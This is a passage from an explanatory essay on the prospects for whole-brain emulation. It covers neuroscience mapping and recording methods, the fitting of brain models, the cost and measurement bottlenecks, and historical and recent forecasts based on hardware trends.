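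Schulman's argument shows that the 6502 is a poor precedent for brain emulation, because the people who copied the chip knew beforehand which details they could ignore. It doesn't show that brain emulation is impossible, and Schulman calls the question open.

### Mandelbaum's objection

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that copying someone's connectome, the wiring diagram of their brain, might not copy their psychology. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many neuropeptides, which can switch a whole circuit on or off. A drug can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing a single connection. An upload made from wiring alone might therefore lack the original's moods and energy. If it also lacked desires, Mandelbaum adds, it might never do anything.

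Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of brain emulation with two options. They can accept a *biological theory* of consciousness, on which conscious experience depends on the brain's particular biological machinery. A computer might then reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. Or they can keep the view that a mind depends on what its parts do rather than what they are made of, but accept that the important parts are smaller than neurons. Mandelbaum calls this "subneural functionalism". He considers it the better response, but thinks it makes brain emulation less attractive. The appeal was the prospect of copying a brain without understanding all of it, and the smaller the important parts are, the more scientists have to understand.

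Supporters have a good answer to part of this. Several of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail for emulation include chemistry as well as wiring. A model also doesn't have to follow every molecule of serotonin to include its effects. It might be enough to track the concentration in each region and adjust how easily the neurons there fire. Experiments by Randi and colleagues show that researchers can detect chemical signalling from its effects on other neurons, without observing the chemicals directly.

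The biological theory raises the separate question of whether an emulation that reproduced the brain's workings would be conscious. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the theory is true, and two other leading theories of consciousness he discusses are compatible with a conscious computer. But for someone who hopes to survive by being uploaded, an emulation that feels nothing would be a failure, however accurate.

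His point about the added difficulty of modeling smaller parts is harder to answer. At Sandberg and Bostrom's sixth level, a model of a human brain has to track nearly 10¹⁷ chemical concentrations. A future computer could store and update that many numbers, but researchers would still have to measure them or discover rules that generate them from something easier to measure, such as each cell's type.

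## Whether more computing power could help build the missing model

The best reply to the modelling objection is that more computing power could lead to an emulation by speeding up neuroscience. The objection is correct that a faster computer doesn't contain the missing facts about brains, and that training a bigger imitator of Jerry Rice won't produce them. But neuroscientists already use computers to discover such facts, and they might discover them much sooner with a million times more computing power.

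Software already does much of the work of tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. Other programs learn from recordings of neurons, which are far better evidence about a brain than behaviour is. AI might eventually carry out neuroscience research itself.

### Tracing neurons with software

The software that maps a brain's wiring follows each neuron from one image of a slice to the next. It may mistakenly break one neuron into several pieces or join two neurons into one. People then scroll through the images to find and correct these mistakes, a process researchers call proofreading.

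Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. They attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes and AI tracing, which reduced the human labour.

Proofreading still takes a great deal of labour. Schons estimates that a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. The map of the male fly's nervous system published in September 2026 fits that estimate, since 44 years of work on 166,700 neurons comes to just under half an hour each. A mouse neuron has many more branches and can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.5 million working years.

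PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research released in 2025, cuts the work of proofreading about 80-fold. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. The network scores how plausible a cell would look if two fragments were joined, and the program rejects implausible joins. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, while imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million. Dividing the proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, so proofreading would no longer be the main expense.

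This is good evidence for the reply, because software nearly eliminated what had been the largest cost. But a faster computer alone wouldn't have been enough, because the network also needed thousands of examples that people had corrected by hand. The non-profit E11 Bio used chemistry to address the same problem. Its method makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which antibodies stain so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

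At these prices, mapping a human brain is still far too expensive. Schons calculates that the cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent to map one for a billion dollars. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, or perhaps $12 with an 80-fold saving. Even if software did almost all the proofreading, he expects the first human map would cost about $100 billion, much of it for microscopes.

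Storing the images would also be an obstacle, but one that cheaper hardware would remove directly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would leave 16 to 22 exabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 20 exabytes for a year costs $4.8 billion. The finished model would need only a few petabytes, roughly a millionth of the space needed for the uncompressed images.

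A perfect wiring diagram would still leave most of each neuron's settings unknown. Researchers hope to learn those from neurons at work.

### Training models on recordings of neurons

Centaur's internal activity matched brain scans more closely after it was trained only on people's choices. A model trained on recordings of neurons should match brain activity much better.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse's visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes sight. They had shown films to mice and recorded about 67,000 neurons over 900 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network with four parts:

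1. One part uses the film and the position of the mouse's pupil to work out what image falls on its retina.
2. Another keeps track of the mouse's behaviour, such as how fast it is running.
3. A large core network combines this information.
4. A readout turns the core's internal values into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

The core is the same for every mouse. The team kept it fixed and retrained only the other parts for each animal, which let them pool data from eight mice. The predictions were more accurate than those of networks trained from scratch on one mouse, which suggests the core had learned something about mouse vision in general. The model also predicted responses to new films, and its simulated neurons preferred the same orientations and image positions as the real ones.

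Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, calls the model a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. He also helps lead MICrONS, which recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Wang and colleagues used that map and found that what their model had learned about a neuron's responses helped predict its cell type and some features of its connections. If this works widely, models of activity could help fill gaps in brain maps.

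The twin is also an imitation, but of neural activity instead of speech. Nothing in its core corresponds to the mouse's synapses, and it predicts each neuron's activity from the core, not from the other neurons that connect to that neuron. If an experimenter silenced a hundred neurons, the model would have no direct way to predict how their neighbours would react.

Predicting a whole brain is harder. ZAPBench, a public benchmark from 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons, most of the brain of one larval zebrafish. The fish watched moving stripes, flashes and other patterns in nine tasks while its head was held in place. Given a stretch of this activity, a program has to predict what comes next. Researchers can leave one task out of the training data to test how well the program predicts activity in a task it wasn't trained on.

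Immer and colleagues trained a network directly on microscope video of a fish's brain. Given only a short stretch of video before predicting, it beat programs that work from a separate activity trace for each neuron. Given a longer stretch, the two approaches did about equally well. On the task the network had never seen, its advantage was clearer when predicting the next moment than when predicting further ahead. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, whereas Wang and colleagues had benefited from pooling data across mice. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against concluding much from one early failure.

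The microscope captured the whole brain only about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly for the fastest neurons in the fish. A bigger network can't reliably recover the timing of spikes that occurred between two pictures. A map of the brain's wiring may help more. The team also scanned this fish's brain with an electron microscope, and Schons expected the full map in 2026. Collecting matched activity and wiring data has taken hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million.

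### Simulators that adjust their own settings

Once researchers have a map and some recordings, they need to find settings that make the simulated neurons behave like the real ones. Newer simulators can search for these settings by *gradient descent*, the method that trains language models. The simulator runs, compares its output with the recording, and calculates whether a small increase in each setting would raise or lower the error. Then it adjusts all the settings slightly to lower the error, and runs again.

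A technique called automatic differentiation finds the effect of every setting at once, typically with about as much computation as a few runs of the model, whereas testing the settings one at a time would take at least one run for each. Gradient descent uses these effects to adjust the settings, and it supplied the missing values in the fly model that learned to detect motion. A model of a human brain with trillions of settings would probably need some such method, and every step would take a vast amount of computation.

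But gradient descent only looks for settings that fit the data. Take the earlier example of neurons A and B, which both connect to neuron C and are always equally active. When A and B are at 10 and C is at 20, the squared error is

E = (10a + 10b − 20)²

where a and b are the strengths of the two connections. A small change in a affects the error exactly as much as the same change in b, so every step moves both strengths by the same amount. The gap between them never changes, and the result depends on where the search starts:

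| Starting a and b | Final a and b | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and −2 | 3 and −1 | 0 |

With a million times more computing power, the simulator could try more starting points, but this still wouldn't show which answer was right. Suppose an experimenter silences B, leaves A at 10, and finds that C falls to 15. Adding (10a − 15)² to the error leaves only one solution with zero error, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and gradient descent with a suitable step size will reach it from any starting point.

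Real neurons are much messier, but the same principle applies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can fit models of neurons with far less data if they perturb the neurons instead of only observing them. Computation could make those experiments more productive. A laboratory could fit a thousand different models to its existing recordings, look for the neuron whose silencing would make the models' predictions differ most, and silence that neuron next.

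### One network for all brain data

Most existing brain data come in mismatched pieces, with the wiring from one mouse, recordings of single neurons from another, and EEG (electrical signals from the scalp) from a third. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern Branwen proposes training a single huge neural network, of a kind he calls an AUNN, on all of these data.

Branwen would divide the brain into regions and give the network a label for the region and another for the individual. For each region, the network would learn to predict whatever detailed data existed and pass a compressed summary to other regions. Together, the regions would also have to reproduce whole-brain measurements, such as EEG, scans, or even the person's IQ. If the overall result was wrong, training would change both the regions and the connections between them.

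Researchers could later replace the learned version of each region with a realistic simulation, one at a time. Branwen also hopes that a good general model would reduce the scanning needed to copy a particular person, because it would already represent what human brains have in common. He takes some encouragement from image generators, since the better ones need fewer examples to learn a new subject.

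A scheme like this could make use of a million times more computing power. Branwen acknowledges that some brain regions have almost no detailed data from any animal, and he admits to "furiously handwaving" about how measurements of the whole brain would train the separate parts. Since very different arrangements of neurons can produce the same EEG, the network could fill an unmeasured region with a plausible but wrong arrangement. The proposal is untested, and its best feature may be that researchers could check each learned region against the real one replacing it.

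### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

A large attempt to learn a brain model from human recordings began in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the work, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to give the amount.

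Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten campaigns, each covering a different kind of mental activity. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team records them in turn with a powerful magnetic resonance scanner, which measures blood flow and oxygen at a resolution of about a millimetre, and with wearable magnetic sensors, which track brain activity from one millisecond to the next. The researchers will train a model on both sets of recordings and the people's behaviour, then test it on conditions and data sets it hasn't seen.

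The boldest part of the plan is the team's "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model which has to match both kinds of recording, plus rich behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. The resolution alone is reason for doubt. Researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex and found about 16,000 neurons, so a scanner that records one value per cubic millimetre combines thousands of cells, and it measures their blood supply rather than their spikes. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph because it has learned from millions of sharp ones. To do the same for brain scans, it would need recordings from single neurons, which researchers can usually make only in tiny areas of the brain in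 patients who need surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues say that non-invasive recordings lack the detail an emulation needs.

These doubts apply to the project only as a route to emulation. Its stated purpose is to predict how human brains respond to sights, tasks and treatments, and a model could do that well without representing individual neurons. The team will also publish its data and compare the model with simpler ones, so other researchers can see how much the extra complexity helps.

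"Digital twin" can mean something much coarser still. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026) describes nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" built from scans of people in 16 countries. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, each averaging almost a billion neurons, and the researchers tuned it until its simulated scan resembled the person's real one. The models showed differences between healthy people and people with dementia. The team has not yet tested whether a twin can predict how that person's brain will change over time or after treatment.

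### AI that does the neuroscience

Karnofsky's reason for expecting digital people within decades, that advanced AI could greatly speed up science, doesn't depend on any of these methods.

PATHFINDER already does work that people used to do by hand. A far more capable AI could remove most of the obstacles that aren't physical by tracing neurons with almost no human help, writing faster simulators and choosing the most informative experiments.

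Laboratory work would still take time, since a neuroscientist may have to wait weeks for an animal to grow. If half of a project's time is computer work and AI makes that half instantaneous, the project becomes only twice as fast.

More computing power could also let simulations replace some experiments. Nobody knows the full rules by which synapses change as a brain learns, but they must follow from the chemistry inside each synapse. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated one of the tiny bumps on a neuron where synapses form, following about 1,000 molecules. Simulating ten seconds of activity took around 2,400 hours on one processor core. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more chemicals, so one useful simulation might cost between $20,000 and $2 million on today's graphics processors. Growing a real neuron, stimulating it and measuring the result might cost $30 to $100.

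A million-fold fall in the price of computing would bring the cost of the simulation down to between 2 cents and $2. The simulation would then be cheaper than the experiment, and it would show every molecule at every moment, whereas the experiment destroys the cell to measure it once. This may be the strongest argument that sheer computing power could supply missing knowledge about brains. Researchers would still have to find out which molecules each type of synapse contains and how quickly they react, and check some of the simulation's results in real cells. They could make many of these measurements once and use them for every brain.

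### Work that computers can't hurry

Recording from living brains is the hardest part to speed up. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed, except possibly "neural dust", a speculative proposal to scatter tiny sensors through the brain. They think voltage imaging and other methods will keep improving in small, transparent animals, where these limits matter much less.

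Schons estimates that the best optical methods can sample a million cells about 20 times a second. Sampling all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times as many. He also estimates that recording rates have risen about a thousand-fold in 40 years. At that pace, a million-fold gain would take about 80 more years, if physics allows it.

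AI might offer a way around this. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring wiring, molecules and activity together in small animals, then using the data to train models that predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry. Scientists could then apply those models to a dead mouse or human brain without having recorded most of its neurons. More computing power would help a great deal if somebody collected the training data. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Mouse brains would be the first serious test, because a rule that works in fish may fail in mammals.

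Mapping a dead brain has no comparable physical barrier, but it takes an enormous number of microscopes. A recent method, LICONN, swells brain tissue about 16-fold so that the finest branches of its neurons are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take it nearly 900,000 years.

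A microscope called ExA-SPIM collects image data about 56 times as fast as LICONN, though not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. That is a huge sum for neuroscience but less than 1% of what companies now spend on AI infrastructure in a year. Money may therefore be a bigger obstacle to mapping a human brain than time.

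Preparing the tissue takes time whatever the budget. Technicians have to fix it, embed it in gel, swell it and stain it, which takes several days per block, mostly spent waiting. They can process thousands of blocks in parallel, but more computing power wouldn't make the gel set much faster. Experiments on learning are even slower. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail need dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapse before and after it changes.

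If AI far more capable than any human scientist arrived tomorrow, it would still have to measure how neurons change, try the whole method on at least one mouse brain, and then scan a human brain, in roughly that order. At two months per stage, this would take six months if everything worked the first time and the equipment was ready. More than a year seems more likely. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that discovers afterwards that it should have stained another protein has to start again with a different brain.

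Schons expects much less help from AI. He thinks it will speed up some steps extraordinarily, but he doubts that these gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. His optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Much of the difference between his estimate of decades and the estimate above of a year or so comes from different assumptions about AI. Someone who expects AI that can invent new instruments, run thousands of laboratories and attract almost unlimited investment has good reason to expect an earlier date.

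Neither timetable is for emulating a particular person such as Jerry Rice. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each one. To emulate Rice, they would need detailed measurements of his own brain, and the only methods that can map all its synapses can't be used until after his death.

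## Forecasts of brain emulation based on hardware trends

Schons bases his dates on the scanning, recording and testing that laboratories still have to do. Earlier forecasters usually started from computing power. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then extended the trend in past computers to find the year when computers would reach that number. Very few of these forecasts gave a date for an emulation. Some were about human-level AI, and others only about the price of a fast enough machine.

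### Moravec and the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of neurons at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, reasoned in three steps:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports about ten results a second on spots, lines or motion in its part of the image.
2. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
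3. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10¹³ instructions a second.

Moravec estimated that the brain had about a million times the computing power of a typical desktop computer. The cost of computing had fallen a thousand-fold every twenty years, so he expected personal computers to match the brain in forty years, around 2029. Supercomputers needed only a 10,000-fold gain, which he thought would take a little over twenty years.

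The hardware came early. Japan's Earth Simulator was performing more than 10¹³ operations a second by 2004, and consumer graphics cards reached that speed around 2017. (An operation on a graphics card isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.)

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a higher estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he reached by scaling up from the retina by volume alone. He cited Deep Blue as support. This IBM machine had just beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that computing power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since he had no independent measurement of that fraction. He predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ before 2030, and this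 prediction has also held up. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card from 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Neither estimate was for a brain emulation. Moravec pointed out that 10¹⁴ instructions a second leaves only 1,000 a second for each neuron, "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind efficient programs that do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons, using whatever methods suit a computer.

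Moravec did imagine copying a person in the 1989 article. A robot surgeon measures the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models it, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient can press a button to try out the replacement. If it feels no different, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Besides a fast computer, the procedure requires instruments that can read every neuron's signals and "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture". Moravec gave no date for the operation.

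### Kurzweil and the connections

Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A specialised neural computer of the time performed 128 million a second, which falls short by a factor of about 150 million.

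Kurzweil took Moore's law to mean that both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one double every 18 months. A machine whose elements all work at once would therefore become four times as powerful every 18 months. A 150-million-fold gain takes between 13 and 14 of these fourfold gains, or about 20 years, so he expected a personal computer to match the brain's speed in 2012. He expected it to match the brain's memory in 2019.

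Titan, the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2012, reached nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but it cost about $100 million. A good graphics card of that year was more than 6,000 times slower. Kurzweil's main mistake was counting the doubling twice. If computing power had only doubled every 18 months, the same gain would have taken 41 years and his forecast date would have been 2033.

Like Moravec, he didn't claim the hardware would be enough. He wrote that raw speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", because the organisation of the network matters at least as much and the network has to learn. He proposed getting the organisation from brain scans. Engineers could scan parts of a brain to learn the general pattern of its wiring or, with much more difficulty, scan one person's entire brain down to the synapses and recreate it in a computer. He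 expected magnetic resonance scanners to eventually become sharp enough for this. Thirty-four years later, the scanner in Stanford's Digital Brain Project still resolves details only down to about a millimetre, thousands of times the width of a synapse.

### What a million dollars would buy

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail. They used two estimates of how fast processing power per dollar was growing: ten-fold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputer prices, and ten-fold every 6.4 years, based on commodity computers.

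| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each neuron's compartments | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry in each compartment (metabolism) | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins and their many states and locations | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |

A project that spent $1 billion could have the hardware 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the commodity trend.

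The 2019 date was much too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the TOP500 test, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Less precise arithmetic is cheaper, but $1 million of H100 chips, at roughly $30,000 each, still performs only about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, or ten-fold every 5.8 years, which is much closer to the roadmap's slower trend. At that rate, $1 million should buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in the early 2030s.

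Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulations "should be possible before mid-century" if the electrical level is detailed enough. This conclusion, from their chapter on computer requirements, assumes that the scan and the model are already available.

### Sandberg's model of the slowest input

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other inputs. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each outcome occurs. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready:

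T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Sandberg's model estimates when enough computing power will be affordable from three randomly drawn inputs: the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical level; a budget between $1 million and $1 billion; and a curve for the future price of computing. The model assumes that serious research on scanning and interpreting the scans starts between 2014 and 2044, and that scanning then takes about a decade. The time for neuroscience varies much more widely because Sandberg thought it the hardest part to estimate.

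Suppose one run draws the electrical level, a budget of $100 million, and a price curve on which that budget buys 10²² operations a second in 2045. Research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, and neuroscience takes 35. The table shows this invented run and two variations.

| | Computing ready | Scanning ready | Neuroscience ready | Emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2045 | 2042 | 2065 | 2065 |
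| Computing ready ten years earlier | 2035 | 2042 | 2065 | 2065 |
| Neuroscience takes 10 years, not 35 | 2045 | 2042 | 2040 | 2045 |

Faster progress in computing makes no difference to the original run, because neuroscience is the slowest input. A forecast based on hardware trends alone therefore gives only the earliest possible date. If each of the three inputs independently had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

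Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. The hardware never became good enough in a fifth of all runs, because Sandberg's price curves eventually level off.

Computing was the last input to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. This result, which seems to support the emphasis on hardware, depends heavily on which curve Sandberg fitted to the price of computing. With a different set of historical prices, the median date moved to 2059 and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%. With a simple exponential curve, which followed the slower growth of the whole twentieth century, the median moved to 2115. Sandberg says that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its dates also depend on the assumption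 that neuroscientists can work out how to turn a scan into a working model.

How much warning people get also depends on which input arrives last. If computing comes last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals years earlier and be waiting for more powerful computers. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and computers might already be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

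### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large projects tried to build detailed brain models while supercomputers were improving rapidly. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. In a 2009 lecture, he promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2013, the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. The final cost was closer to €600 million.

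When IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced the "cat-scale" simulation in 2009, Markram wrote an angry letter to the company's chief technology officer, objecting that Modha's point neurons left out almost everything that makes a neuron complicated. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project in an open letter that criticised its leadership and narrow scientific focus. After mediators recommended changes, Markram lost his leading role and the project concentrated more on shared tools and data.

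Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The researchers had measured only a small fraction of the connections and filled in the rest using general rules about the shapes and positions of neurons. Even so, the model reproduced several experiments that they hadn't used to tune it. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain and one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human's.

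The fastest supercomputer became about 85 times faster between 2009 and 2019, but Markram's ten years ended without a simulated human brain. The Human Brain Project closed in 2023, leaving detailed brain atlases and a research platform called EBRAINS. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says the project produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. He also warns against treating the project as proof that emulation can't work, because researchers now have complete insect connectomes and much richer recordings than they had in 2005.

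### What the last million-fold gain brought

Supercomputers have already become more than a million times faster since 1997. The most direct result for emulation is that researchers can now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain.

One of these networks, the Digital Brain of 2024, was based on a particular person. Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the team, which used magnetic resonance scans of his brain to guide the density and wiring of the model's 86 billion neurons. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. The team converted the simulated spikes into the kind of signal a brain scanner records and found that it correlated moderately with scans of Feng.

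The model is far from an emulation of Feng. According to Schons, the scan was a million times coarser than the width of a single cell, so the team had to guess how individual neurons connect. To fit the model on a supercomputer, they also reduced the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain.

Measurement has improved much more slowly than computing. According to a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown about 100-fold in 25 years. The largest complete connectome has grown about 550-fold in 40 years, from the worm's to the male fly's, partly because of tracing software. The million-fold gain in computing power helped emulation, but it increased the size of simulations far more than it increased researchers' knowledge of the brains they simulate.

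### Yudkowsky's criticism and the record of AI

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised the practice of using the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In 2021 he argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. Better knowledge reduces the power required, so a date based only on the hardware trend could be too early or too late.

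Yudkowsky compared the method to a forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. AI programs and brains use electricity in completely different ways, and he argued that they use computation just as differently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's immediate target was a 2020 report ("Bio Anchors") by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to *train* a human-level AI, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Holden Karnofsky defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, writing that most of the criticism was directed at assumptions about how AI would develop that the report explicitly did not make.

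Developments since then have supported much of the hardware view. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster computers. He blamed the field's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on hardware, because a typical AI program in 1990 still had only about a million instructions per second, as in 1960. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that improvement in AI since 2020 has come from computing power, as Cotra assumed.

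Cotra's dates still look about twenty years too late to Alexander, mainly because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold because of this and smaller errors. A million-fold gain takes nearly eleven years at the expected rate and less than six at the actual rate. Recalculating a later version of her model with the newer figures gives 2030.

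So hardware growth was a useful guide to AI, and the largest error came from the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could predict from a graph. Neither side's success applies directly to emulation. The brain's own computation is more relevant to emulation than to AI, because an emulation has to reproduce what the brain does, and Yudkowsky accepted that an upload might need more chemical detail than a designed AI. But as their computers grew, AI developers could train on a huge supply of existing text. Schons points out that emulations need comparably abundant biological data, which laboratories still have to collect.

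### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put human-level AI in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted one year before. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the date depends heavily on how human-level AI is defined and even on how the question is worded.

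Emulation forecasts are later and far more spread out. In late 2025, the median answer from 173 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. At another time the median was March 2073, with a range from December 2041 to 2204. The site's users also saw only about a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Volunteers made these forecasts about an event with no close precedent, so the width of the range is probably more informative than the median.

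According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, 26 technology experts surveyed in 2005 gave a median of 2085 for when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The wording sensibly includes knowledge as well as hardware, but an AI that matched the brain's abilities without emulating it might also meet the description.

According to the Allen Institute's article, scientists expect full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. The human estimate is broadly in line with Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s. According to the same article, a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre, but even a vast increase in computing power could leave gaps in the model.
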